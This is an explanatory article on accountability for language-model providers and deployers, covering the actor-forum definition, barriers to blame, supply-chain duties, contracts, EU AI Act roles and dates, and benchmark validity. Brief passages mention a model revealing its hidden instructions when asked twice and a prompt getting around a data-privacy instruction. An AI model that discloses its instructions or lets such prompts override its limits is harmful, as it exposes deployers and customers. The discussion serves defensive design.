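# Holding language-model providers accountable and reducing harm from deployed models

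## What accountability and downstream harm mean for language models

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. People use language models to answer questions, write documents and software, and increasingly carry out whole tasks. A provider is a company that trains a model and makes it available; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A deployer is an organisation that builds the model into its own product, such as a bank with a customer chatbot. Providers try to keep their products from hurting people through trust and safety programmes, which include staff, rules, tests, filters and enforcement.

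These programmes aim to reduce downstream harm and to make someone answerable when it occurs. Downstream harm is the injury or loss that people suffer from a model's use, misuse or malfunction after its release. A provider can achieve either aim without the other, for example by sharply reducing harm without answering to anyone, or by answering fully to a court or regulator for harm it did nothing to prevent.

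Downstream harm includes losses that courts may not yet recognise. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) counts privacy violations, manipulation and automated discrimination as harms, alongside bodily injury and damaged property. The term excludes damage that occurs while a company is still building the model. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of research on accountability for language models, classes exploitative data-labelling work as a pre-deployment harm.

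### An actor and a forum

The usual definition of accountability comes from the study of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens wanted to establish whether the institutions of the European Union answered to anyone, but found the word too loose, calling it "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined accountability more narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can question it and judge the answer, and the actor may face consequences.

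Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of a penalty. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens holds that a penalty must be possible, since otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. He says "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because an ombudsman with no power to fine can still obtain redress, and a televised public grilling can end a career. The forum need not impose the consequence itself. For example, an audit office exposes waste, and parliament then pressures the minister.

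Accountability in this sense differs from control because it comes after the fact. A filter that blocks dangerous requests controls what a model does, but running one doesn't involve explaining anything to anyone. The two are connected, because actors who expect to be questioned later tend to adjust their conduct beforehand.

A hypothetical case shows what else the definition excludes. A pharmacy chain builds an advice chatbot on a provider's model. A father asks the chatbot how much painkiller syrup to give his daughter, and it states ten times the right dose. He gives her that amount, and she goes to hospital.

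If the provider had published a test report showing that its model gets two dosage questions in a hundred wrong, that would have been transparency. A forum could use the report, but no forum would have to read it, and the provider would not owe a reply to anyone who did. Chaturvedi and colleagues call this "publication without consequence".

Suppose an engineer finds that the chatbot gave the wrong dose because it had looked up a leaflet for a different strength of syrup. That finding is an example of explainability, an account of how the system reached its output. Why people decided to launch the product without a check on children's doses is a separate question.

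Liability is the duty to compensate or to pay a penalty. The pharmacy's insurer might pay the family under strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, and the family might never learn what went wrong. Cooper and colleagues distinguish liable parties, who step forward to compensate, from accountable parties, who step forward to answer. Accountability can also occur without liability, as when a legislative committee questions a chief executive in public and no money changes hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often treat responsibility as only a question of who pays.

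A provider answers to several forums at once, and each applies different criteria. A court asks whether the provider's conduct was lawful, an auditor asks whether it followed its procedures, and a patients' charity asks whether children are safe. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. He doubts that public panels and interest groups always count as full forums, because many can neither pass judgement nor impose consequences.

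### Why nobody answers: four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm from computers. In 2022 she, Cooper and other co-authors examined how machine learning had affected each barrier.

*Many hands* is the difficulty of assigning blame when many people and several firms each contributed a part. In machine learning, one group frames the task and gathers data, others choose and tune the model, and another monitors it after launch. Firms also build on models that other firms have trained, so a single component may itself be the work of many hands. Cooper and colleagues wrote this months before ChatGPT appeared, when reuse meant adapting fairly small models such as BERT. Building on someone else's model has since become ordinary practice, so this barrier has grown more than the others. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing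 a fault through such a chain as a solvable technical problem. A forum can also avoid the problem by holding the organisation to account as a whole, a strategy Bovens says courts often follow, but it then doesn't learn who decided what.

*Bugs* are the second barrier to accountability. Programmers have long described errors as a natural hazard of software, for which no one is to blame. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible because it is partly true: statistical models err at some rate, and engineers distrust one that scores 100 per cent. Chaturvedi and colleagues report a proof that a language model calibrated to its training data must state falsehoods at a minimum rate, which depends on how many facts appear in that data only once. They conclude that people must govern such errors rather than wait for them to disappear.

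Although some errors are inevitable, someone chooses how many to accept. The same review gives an example in which a checking program compares a chatbot's answer with medical guidelines and finds support for three of its four claims, a score of 0.75. The answer goes to a human reviewer if the deployer has set the threshold at 0.85, but straight to the user if the threshold is 0.70. The deployer sets the threshold by weighing false alarms against missed errors, and can explain the choice.

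*The computer as scapegoat* means blaming the machine, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Today this excuse often appeals to mathematics. When critics found bias in the risk scores that Northpointe's tool gave American courts, the company replied that different measures of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once and pointed to one by which its tool appeared fair. Cooper and colleagues show how developers can switch between this excuse and the previous one. If a cancer detector with 94 per cent accuracy misses a tumour, the developer can say that the system is performing within its stated error rate. If the patient rejects that as an answer to an individual injury, the developer can call the miss a bug. Language models add another difficulty because they converse, so the injured person deals first with a responsive system and the people behind it become less visible.

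*Ownership without liability* describes firms that claim strong property rights in software while disclaiming responsibility for it in their terms of service. Cooper and colleagues add that companies now cite trade secrets to keep auditors out and scapegoat users. For example, they say Tesla has blamed accidents involving its Autopilot feature on drivers' misuse, when unclear or misleading design may have encouraged it.

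This argument rests on examples rather than measurements, and the 2022 paper includes a counterexample. Many researchers treated discriminatory outputs as a fault to correct, when they could have dismissed them as an unavoidable property of biased data, and expectations of developers rose as a result. The barriers to accountability therefore depend on which excuses people will accept.

### From provider to affected person

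The simplest chain of actors runs from provider to deployer to user to affected person. In the pharmacy case, these are the model company, the pharmacy, the father and the daughter. The user and the affected person are often different people, and the affected person may never have seen the chatbot or agreed to any terms. Real chains include more actors, and Chaturvedi and colleagues add firms that adapt the model, software developers who connect it to documents and tools, and professionals who review what it writes.

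In 2021, Percy and d'Avila Garcez centred accountability on the team that built an application. In *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), they instead spread it along the supply chain, with each layer responsible for its own contribution and for passing documents and contractual assurances to the next. They also want users to share responsibility, which is in tension with the warning about scapegoats. They reply that shared responsibility should not shift blame away from developers, and they object to arrangements that make human supervisors responsible without giving them the means to intervene.

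A provider has less control at each step along this chain. It has the most control over its own model, through training, testing and the decision to release it. It can influence deployers through contracts, usage rules and the power to cut off access, but it reaches their customers mostly through the deployers. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* suggests that deployers should require accounts, restrict what users can ask, and warn or suspend repeat offenders. Deployers can also choose to pass along a scrambled identifier for each user so that Anthropic can locate violations more precisely. A provider may have no relationship with the affected person unless it offers a way to complain. If it has released the model as downloadable weights, anyone can run a copy that the provider can't monitor.

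Deployers also have little power over providers. A deployer can choose another model or negotiate its contract, but it cannot order the provider to change anything. Chaturvedi and colleagues say that accountability breaks down most often between provider and deployer. They give no count, but their reasoning is sound. The deployer answers to the customer for a component it can neither alter nor fully inspect. How much this matters depends on each party's legal duties.

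### From output to injury

A second chain consists of the events by which a wrong or dangerous output can lead to harm. A provider has different ways to intervene at each step.

| Step | The pharmacy case | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| A request reaches the model | The father asks about a dose | Screen requests; block suspended accounts |
| The model produces an output | It states ten times the right dose | Train it to ask for the syrup's strength, or to decline |
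| The output reaches a person or sets off an action | The dose appears on his phone | Check the output; withhold it or attach a warning |
| Someone relies on it | He measures out the syrup | Show sources and doubts; require deployers to add human review |
| Someone suffers injury | The girl falls ill | Detect the pattern, alert the deployer, stop a repeat |
| Someone repairs the injury, or nobody does | The hospital treats her; the family complains | Keep records, explain, compensate |

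OpenAI's *How to use the moderation API* shows developers how to place checks at two of these points, before a request reaches the model and before the answer reaches the user. These checks may miss errors that are hard to recognise, such as a wrong dose in polite and confident prose, which looks much like a right one.

Counting bad outputs is a poor way to measure harm because harm also depends on the later steps. If a pharmacist reads a wrong answer first and corrects it, the error injures nobody. Accurate answers can also cause harm, for example by helping a fraudster. Human review is also less reliable than it sounds. Percy and d'Avila Garcez compare finding errors in fluent machine text to hunting for discoloured pixels in a photograph. When a model acts as an agent that sends payments or runs code, the action may be complete before anyone could review it. Protection then has to come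 from permissions and spending limits set beforehand, or from the ability to undo the action afterwards.

### Where trust and safety programmes came from

Model providers adopted an existing profession, trust and safety. Before the early 2000s, almost no technology company had a dedicated safety team, according to *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, a history by the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA). Site owners removed abuse as they saw fit, and organised efforts mostly targeted spam. The auction site eBay was an early user of the name "trust and safety". TSPA's *Introduction to Trust & Safety* explains that "trust" meant trust among eBay's users and in the company, and "safety" meant protecting them.

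Guarna (2026), in *From the virtual community to “Trust and Safety”*, uses company documents to give a less flattering account. eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, wanted buyers and sellers to police one another. As eBay became a public multinational, its chief executive, Meg Whitman, wanted a centrally regulated marketplace, and talk of protecting users gave central control a moral justification. Other platforms copied the model. Social media companies then expanded it into a large operation, with moderation teams, published figures on removals and, at Facebook in 2020, an Oversight Board that the company set up and funded.

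Platforms policed what other people posted, and in American law Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shielded them from liability for that content and left them free to moderate it. A language model's provider makes the system that writes the content, and it is for the courts to decide whether Section 230 covers that too. Moderation work has also changed. The newsletter essay Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation* describes platform moderation as a long series of decisions to keep or remove items. A chatbot has no stock of posts to review, and most conversations involve one person and one model, so moderators have far fewer of the behavioural clues they used to rely on. A former TikTok safety worker nonetheless argues in Tech Policy Press' *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* that many of the problems parallel old ones. Both accounts can be right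 if experience in writing rules carries over better than the tools for detecting violations.

A present-day programme starts with a usage policy that tells customers what they may not do. Before release, staff who know the likely abuses advise on the model's training, and testers, sometimes outside specialists, try to make it produce harmful outputs. After release, automated systems and reviewers enforce the policy, while investigators look for new kinds of misuse and attack. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a team like this, with specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* adds monitoring after deployment and certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. These are the company's own descriptions of its work. By Bovens's definition,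 nearly all of these measures are control rather than accountability. Only the certification involves an outside body judging the company, and that body assesses the management system rather than any particular injury.

### Testing a claim of accountability

Research offers little help in telling whether such arrangements work. Chaturvedi and colleagues searched five databases for work published between January 2022 and March 2026 and kept 122 studies out of 4,512 records. They graded only 28 of the 122 as high quality, and they found four persistent gaps:

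- Authors call for human oversight without saying what the human reviews, when, with what information, or with what authority to overrule the machine.
- No shared measures of accountability exist. The eight public test collections that the review lists all score a model's outputs or its security, and none scores oversight or redress.
- Technical researchers and governance researchers work largely apart.
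- Few studies test whether oversight stops harmful outputs, or whether responding to a failure changes anything afterwards.

The reviewers excluded company white papers, so providers may have evidence that the review missed. But a forum can't use evidence that stays inside a company. Enforcement and redress, the part of accountability that most directly affects people who have been harmed, received the least attention.

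Until better measures exist, asking five questions will expose most empty claims. These extend the questions asked of any accountability arrangement by Bovens and by Cooper and colleagues.

1. Who answers? The reply should name a company or an office-holder. "The system" is a scapegoat, and "everyone in the supply chain" is many hands again.
2. For what? A provider might answer for its model's error rate, for its decision to release, or for one child's overdose. Companies find it easier to answer for the first than for the last.
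3. To whom? A forum must be able to ask questions the company did not choose. An advisory board that sees only what management shows it hardly qualifies.
4. On what evidence? Someone has to have kept the prompt, the output, the model version and the record of who approved what, and the forum has to be able to obtain them.
5. With what consequence? It can be a fine, a forced correction, a withdrawn product or a ruined reputation. A safety committee that has met for years without changing a single release decision gives reason to doubt that there is one.

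## Assigning duties to providers, deployers and users

After an injury, each company in the chain has a reason to blame another. Before release, the companies can divide the work of preventing injuries, and a forum that later examines who should have prevented one can check how they divided it.

An online household-appliance shop might pay a provider for each use of a language model and build a customer-service assistant on it. The assistant would answer questions, look up orders and start returns in a chat window with the shop's logo. Before launch, the shop and the provider would have to settle who will stop the assistant from giving wrong advice, leaking customers' data, or helping someone who wants to abuse it.

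### Four tests for placing a duty

The most important test for assigning a duty is which party can change the thing that might go wrong. The provider controls how it trains the model and when it replaces one version with another. The shop controls the assistant's instructions, the documents it draws on and the actions it may take. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that software companies have sometimes pushed risk management onto end users, which can undermine risk management when those users have no practical control.

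One party rarely knows everything about a risk. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than the model's developer, yet they adapt it to the settings where harm occurs. Users know best what they will use the model for, but may know nothing of its weaknesses. For example, a shop that deploys a model knows that it sells gas heaters, while the provider knows how often the model invents safety instructions. Each fact is of little use without the other, so a test based on who knows about the risk often produces a duty to inform another party.

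Duties should also depend on who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should place responsibility on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. If a model reveals its hidden instructions to anyone who asks twice, the provider can fix the problem once so that thousands of deployers don't each have to build their own fix. If a shop's chatbot gives the wrong returns period, the shop can correct it in minutes, while the provider has no way of knowing the right answer. The comparison should also count the useful answers that a precaution blocks. A provider could prevent bad advice about heaters by forbidding all advice about heaters, but that would be expensive for a shop that sells them.

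The last test is whether a company profits from a risky use. Profit bears more on who should pay for harm afterwards, which is a matter for liability law, than on who can prevent it. A company that earns money from the use can pay for precautions, and it seems unfair for it to keep the income while others bear the harm. But a company can profit without being able to prevent the harm. A marketing agency, for example, might earn commission on every sale the assistant makes without being able to change its answers.

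When the tests point to different parties, the duty should usually go to the party with control. A provider can share what it knows, and the parties can split the cost of a precaution by contract, but a provider will rarely let a customer retrain its main model.

### Three failures and who can prevent them

Suppose a shop's AI assistant tells a customer that she can return an opened coffee machine within 60 days, when the shop allows 30. The shop is best placed to prevent this because it can supply the current policy, make the assistant quote it, and send disputed refunds to staff. If the model had the right policy and misread it, only the provider can change the model to make such errors less common. The shop therefore needs the provider to tell it how often the model departs from the documents it is given, and to warn it before the model changes. The provider needs the failed conversations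 from the shop, with the model version and the policy document, to tell a misreading from an out-of-date policy. The customer asked because she didn't know the policy, so she can do little except report the answer.

Whether the shop's assistant leaks customer data depends mainly on which records it can open. If it can search every order in the database, an instruction to keep other people's orders private may be the only protection, and somebody will eventually find a prompt that gets around it. The shop can instead write ordinary software that gives the assistant only the records of the customer who has logged in, so that it can't reveal another customer's address. Because the conversations pass through the provider's computers, the provider must secure them and tell the shop how long it keeps them, who can read them and whether it trains on them. The shop should tell the provider if it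 plans to send sensitive data, and ask customers not to type card numbers into the chat.

Abuse is different because the user, who is best able to prevent it, is causing it deliberately. For example, a fraudster might use a shop's assistant to write convincing messages about a delayed delivery and send them to strangers. The shop's terms forbid this, but the fraudster will ignore them. The shop can confine the assistant to its own products and orders, require a login and limit the number of messages. The provider can train the model to refuse and look for the same pattern across many deployers' products, which no single shop can see. They need a way to warn each other, since the shop knows which account is involved but only the provider can see the wider pattern. The scrambled user identifiers that Anthropic accepts from deployers serve this purpose.

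### Failures that grow along the chain

Real supply chains are often longer. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes companies that reach a model through a cloud host, tune it on data from another supplier and connect it to documents that change continuously. An assistant may also call a search engine, and the search company may not know that the product uses its results. The Centre on Regulation in Europe published Schnurr's paper in a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others.

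In such a chain, a small change can cause a large failure even when every company does what it promised. Suppose the provider updates its model to write more warmly, and the cloud host moves its customers to the new version overnight. The shop's filter holds back any answer containing "you are entitled to", but the new model writes "of course you can", so the filter no longer catches anything. The assistant grants refunds the shop doesn't owe, and a connected payment tool pays them. Each component has passed its own tests, and every other deployer received the same update that night.

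The shop has to test the assembled product because it put the parts together. The upstream companies owe it notice of changes, continued access to the old version while it retests, and a contact who is available at night. The shop should also cap what the payment tool can pay without approval, since it can't foresee every way an upstream change will affect its customers. Testing the parts separately is even less informative when several agents work together because, as Schnurr observes, their interaction may produce behaviour that an assessment of each model would not reveal.

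### What contracts can and cannot move

Contracts between provider and deployer shift responsibility in three main ways. A usage policy lists forbidden uses and required precautions. It makes the deployer responsible for some of the provider's safety work, and the provider can enforce it by closing the deployer's account. A disclaimer limits what the provider promises, for example by stating that answers may be wrong and that the customer must check them. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, usually when an outsider sues.

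An indemnity may require the shop to cover the provider if a customer sues over the assistant's advice, or the provider to cover the shop if an author sues over copied text. Microsoft and OpenAI began offering business customers protection against copyright claims in 2023. Microsoft's protection applied only if the customer used the built-in filters, a condition that rewards precaution. An unconditional indemnity can make the protected party less careful by reducing what that party has to lose. The indemnity is also worth only as much as the other party can pay.

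A contract binds the parties who signed it, but people affected by a model may not have signed one. Someone who buys a coffee machine from a shop that uses a model has no contract with the model's provider, and someone who receives a fraudster's message written with the model has no contract with anyone involved. A shop that reaches the model through a cloud host has a contract with the host but perhaps none with the company that trained the model. Even a signed transfer of responsibility may not prevent harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that recording a downstream company as the owner of a system doesn't by itself make that company responsible for layers it cannot control.

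A contract that gives the shop a duty should therefore also give it the means to perform that duty. Before signing, the shop should look for:

- the model's known weaknesses, in writing
- a notice period for new versions, and the right to delay a change
- rules on storing, reading and training on customers' conversations
- a deadline for the provider to respond to a serious fault
- the cap on each indemnity, and whatever cancels it.

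A small shop will often have to accept the provider's standard terms. If those terms make it responsible for faults it can't see or fix, it can still limit what the assistant does or choose another model.

### Roles under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets some duties by law, though its terms differ from the industry's. Article 3 defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for purely personal purposes. The appliance shop is therefore the provider of its assistant, and it also becomes the deployer when it starts using the assistant.

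| Role in the Act | Who this could be | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The company that trained the rented model | Document the model and inform those who build on it; for the most powerful models, also assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Provider of a high-risk system | A firm that builds a tool for scoring loan applicants | Manage risks, keep records, meet standards of accuracy and security, and monitor the system after sale |
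| Deployer of a high-risk system | A bank that uses the tool | Follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee it |
| Firm that modifies a system | A shop that turns a general chatbot into a credit scorer | Take over the high-risk provider's duties |

Most customer-service assistants fall outside the high-risk class in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists marking exams, sorting job applications and scoring people for credit among the high-risk uses. A shop whose assistant answers questions about coffee machines mainly has to make sure customers know they are talking to an AI. If the shop starts using the assistant to judge which customers can be trusted with a loan, that use falls in the high-risk class.

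The European Commission's *Article 25* page sets out three ways a company can become the provider of a high-risk system that somebody else built. It can put its own name on the system, modify it substantially, or give an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The text allows contracts to allocate the obligations differently only in the first case. When another company becomes the provider, the original provider gives up that role but must supply technical documentation, details of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

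The original provider can avoid that duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, and cautious providers have good reason to include one. Under a separate rule, suppliers of models and other components must agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on what information, access and help they will give. But the Act doesn't specify how much help is enough. Schnurr worries that suppliers who find the obligation uncertain or excessive may refuse to serve high-risk uses at all, including valuable ones in medicine.

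*Governance-as-Code* (2026) notes that a company building on someone else's model can largely rely on the model provider's documentation and does not have to account for data it never controlled. The duties are less certain for a company that changes the model itself. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds it unclear how much change makes a company the provider of a new model. In July 2025 the Commission suggested a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original. A company that only adjusts a model's tone would use far less.

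Ordinary customers have almost no duties under the Act. Deployers' obligations do not apply to people using AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. The fraudster in the example is subject to criminal law and the shop's terms of use.

### Dates and fines

Much published guidance gives the wrong date for the high-risk duties. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, told companies to plan for that date unless lawmakers formally changed it. They did so with days to spare. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. The dates now in force, from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI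 Act*, are these:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency rules; enforcement begins, including against model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit |
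| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The rules on handing over information and on written agreements with suppliers are among those postponed, so high-risk firms must rely on ordinary contracts until the rules take effect.

Lawmakers justified the delay on the grounds that technical standards were missing and national authorities did not yet exist. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, and had published only one of the expected standards by October 2026. Raposo (2026), who considers the high-risk rules excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels mainly gained time.

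Article 99 of the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching most duties of high-risk providers and deployers. Article 101 sets the same maximum for providers of general-purpose models. The maximum for banned practices is €35 million or 7 per cent. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. Under the 2026 amendments, fines also cover failure to share information with a new provider or to make the required agreement with a supplier. The Commission supervises general-purpose models, while a national authority would usually supervise the appliance shop.

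### The provider or the use?

The Act places duties at both ends of the chain. Some people would prefer to concentrate them at one.

The provider is well placed to bear duties because it makes decisions that every later product inherits and knows things about the model that nobody else can find out. If it leaves a fault in place, the makers of thousands of products must each notice the fault and work around it, often without the skill to do so. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, adds that some models should not be deployed until someone independent has evaluated them.

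People who favour regulating how models are used reply that a model's output is rarely harmful in itself. Instructions for disconnecting a gas heater may be useful to an engineer and dangerous to a customer, and the shop deploying the model knows which of them is asking. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told NTIA that regulators should focus on the organisations operating algorithms, because they make the most important decisions about how algorithms affect society. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes a similar reluctance to hold makers liable for general-purpose systems that have many lawful uses. A provider held responsible for every use would also have reason to ban many legitimate ones, or to inspect its customers' businesses closely.

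The provider should have the main duty to prevent faults that would appear in almost any product built on the model, while the deployer should have the main duty to prevent harm that depends on facts about particular customers, goods or decisions. NTIA concluded that both should be accountable, and that developers should tell deployers about intended uses while deployers report actual effects back to developers.

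### How weak rules downstream can lower safety

Economic theory supplies another reason not to regulate use alone. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a game between a "generalist", which makes a model, and a "specialist", which adapts it. It runs as follows:

1. A regulator sets a minimum safety level for one company, both or neither.
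2. The companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist builds the model to some level of safety and pays for it.
4. The specialist can add more safety, at its own expense.
5. The product earns revenue, which the companies share. If either had walked away, both would have earned nothing.

In the simplest version safety is a single number, and the product earns more the safer it is. Let *g* be the safety that the generalist adds and *s* the safety that the specialist adds. Suppose that revenue equals total safety, *g* + *s*, that the companies split it equally, and that each company's cost is the square of what it adds. Their profits are then:

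- generalist: ½(*g* + *s*) − *g*²
- specialist: ½(*g* + *s*) − *s*²

Without regulation each company adds 0.25, because beyond that point more safety costs it more than its half of the extra revenue. Different minimum levels lead to these outcomes:

| Minimum safety level | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
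| Specialist's product: 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Specialist's product: 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist's product: 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Generalist's model: 0.50; specialist's product: 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.38 for the specialist's product lowers final safety by about a quarter. Without the rule, a generalist that spent nothing on safety would end up with a product at 0.25 and lose a third of its profit. With the rule, the specialist must reach 0.38 anyway, so the generalist stops spending on safety and still collects half the revenue. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple game, for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak minimum lowers safety. But a weak minimum can also have no effect, as one of 0.30 would here. A minimum of 0.60 would raise safety, though the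 specialist would do nearly all the work and earn nothing.

Rules for both companies can leave each better off. They might like to agree privately that each will add 0.50, but once the generalist has invested, the specialist gains by adding less. A legal minimum makes the specialist's promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

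The model's assumptions only partly fit the shop. It treats safety as something either company can supply. Either can restrict access to customers' records, but no shop can add enough safeguards to make up for a language model that misreads documents. The economic model also assumes that buyers pay for safety and that the regulator can measure it and enforce the minimum. The proof covers only one generalist and one specialist. A real provider sells to thousands of deployers, many of them outside any particular rule, and would risk losing them if it cut safety to exploit a rule that binds a few. In an illustration with three specialists that also included performance, a rule for the specialists alone still lowered safety in two of the three products. This is evidence that the mechanism is possible, but not an estimate of how often it occurs in real markets.

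The AI Act places duties on model providers as well as on those downstream, and the providers' duties came first. The danger is greater where a government regulates only particular uses, or where a provider uses its contracts to leave all the safety work to deployers.

### When anyone can download the model

The division of duties changes when a provider publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced. The provider cannot monitor the copies, suspend the people who run them, or recall the model after discovering a fault, and anyone can retrain a copy to remove its refusals.

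A shop that ran such a copy itself would take over tasks a provider normally does, such as watching for abuse, securing conversations and installing corrected versions. It would also gain some protection, because nobody else could change the model without warning and customers' messages could stay on the shop's own machines. If a hosting company ran the copy instead, it would control access and could do much of the monitoring.

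The provider still controls everything up to publication, so most of its duties have to apply before then. It should test how the model behaves in its original form and what it can do after others have altered it. The Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, told NTIA that a thorough evaluation of dangerous capabilities must let testers fine-tune the model (train it further). After publication, the provider can still announce faults, release corrected versions and receive complaints, but it can't make anyone install a correction.

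European law partly reflects this shift in control. The AI Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties. Providers of general-purpose models get less relief. Even when the model is free, they must make written agreements with firms that build high-risk systems on it. It is unclear how a provider would do this with companies it doesn't know are using its model.

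The new ban on sexual deepfakes deals with the problem more directly. It covers systems intended to generate such images, and systems that lack adequate safeguards and foreseeably and repeatably generate them without significant technical modification. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to generate such images. Under the European Union regulation, corrective measures should be reasonable given how the provider released the system, including open-source release. A provider therefore can't escape the ban by arguing that it no longer controls copies of a system it published without adequate safeguards.

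### Naming a person inside the company

When a company has a duty, someone in it must do the work. The IAPP article describes a common misconception among deployers that compliance is "the vendor's job". Departments within a company can make the same mistake, as when engineers assume that the lawyers checked the returns policy and the lawyers assume that customer service did.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it. The same rule makes sense for an ordinary assistant. In the appliance shop, the head of customer service could be responsible for the accuracy of advice, the security manager for access to orders, and one executive for the decision to launch. For each duty, the shop's list should name the person responsible and a deputy, and give the evidence that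 person must keep and the date of the next review. The executive should also know who will report a serious incident if the law requires it.

Model providers also need to record who approved the rules for a model's behaviour, who accepted its remaining faults and who authorised its release. *The Conscience Fallacy* argues that existing rules fail to trace a model's judgement back to the many people who shaped it, and these records can supply part of that history. The company still answers to outsiders, and the people named should not become scapegoats for launches they had no power to stop.

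The named person therefore needs access to the relevant conversations, a budget for repairs and the authority to switch the assistant off without asking anyone. The shop can test the arrangement by staging a fault on a Sunday evening and timing how long the assistant stays online. If the security manager has to ring the executive for permission to switch it off, the shop should either give the manager that authority or make the executive responsible for the duty.

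## Turning a harm into a test, and what the result proves

Anyone with a duty to prevent a harm needs a way to find out whether a model causes it. Before release, they usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Staff send the items to the model, score its answers and report a number, such as the share of dangerous requests it refused. How closely that number relates to people getting hurt depends on the choices the benchmark's designers made when they turned the harm into a test.

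Psychologists have the same difficulty with tests of intelligence or personality. They call the attribute a test is meant to measure its construct, and a test has construct validity if its scores reflect that attribute. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) applies a strict version of this idea, in which the attribute must exist and differences in it must cause the differences in scores.

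Benchmark developers define the harm, write a rule for acceptable answers, collect prompts, decide how to score the answers and sometimes grade how serious each failure is. *AILuminate* (2025), which describes a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, follows roughly this order, with an assessment standard first, then prompts, an automatic evaluator and grades. At any step, the test can start to measure something other than the harm, and careful work later won't correct this.

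### Defining the harm and writing the rule

A provider can't observe in a laboratory whether someone in distress injures themselves after talking to a chatbot, so it tests what the model writes. OpenAI drew up taxonomies of mental-health conversations that set out how it wants its models to respond. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI estimated that answers falling short of this standard had become 65 to 80 per cent less common. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, compliance in tests rose from 77 to 91 per cent for suicide-related prompts and from 27 to 92 per cent for prompts about psychosis. These figures show that the model meets OpenAI's standard more often. They would also show that fewer people get hurt if meeting the standard prevents injuries, but that clinical claim needs its own evidence.

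Experts do not always agree on what a good answer is. The clinicians who rated OpenAI's outputs agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time (The Star, *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations*, 2025), so roughly a quarter of the verdicts depended on who gave them. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks and heard two views of such disagreement. A developer working on mental health treated it as an obstacle and used group discussions and several rounds of labelling to reduce it among expert raters. Another thought a benchmark should record the range of opinion, because people in different parts of the world recognise different stereotypes. Pressing for agreement makes sense when there is a right answer, as with a dose of medicine, but with stereotypes it may only hide whose opinion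 was adopted.

Some benchmarks take their rules from laws and company policies. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) derived 314 risk categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, so an outsider can check where each rule came from. But companies can change their policies. OpenAI's revised policy of January 2024 dropped its specific rule on military uses, and the newer versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer than 10 per cent of requests in that category. Whether those versions had become less safe depends on which policy the tester uses.

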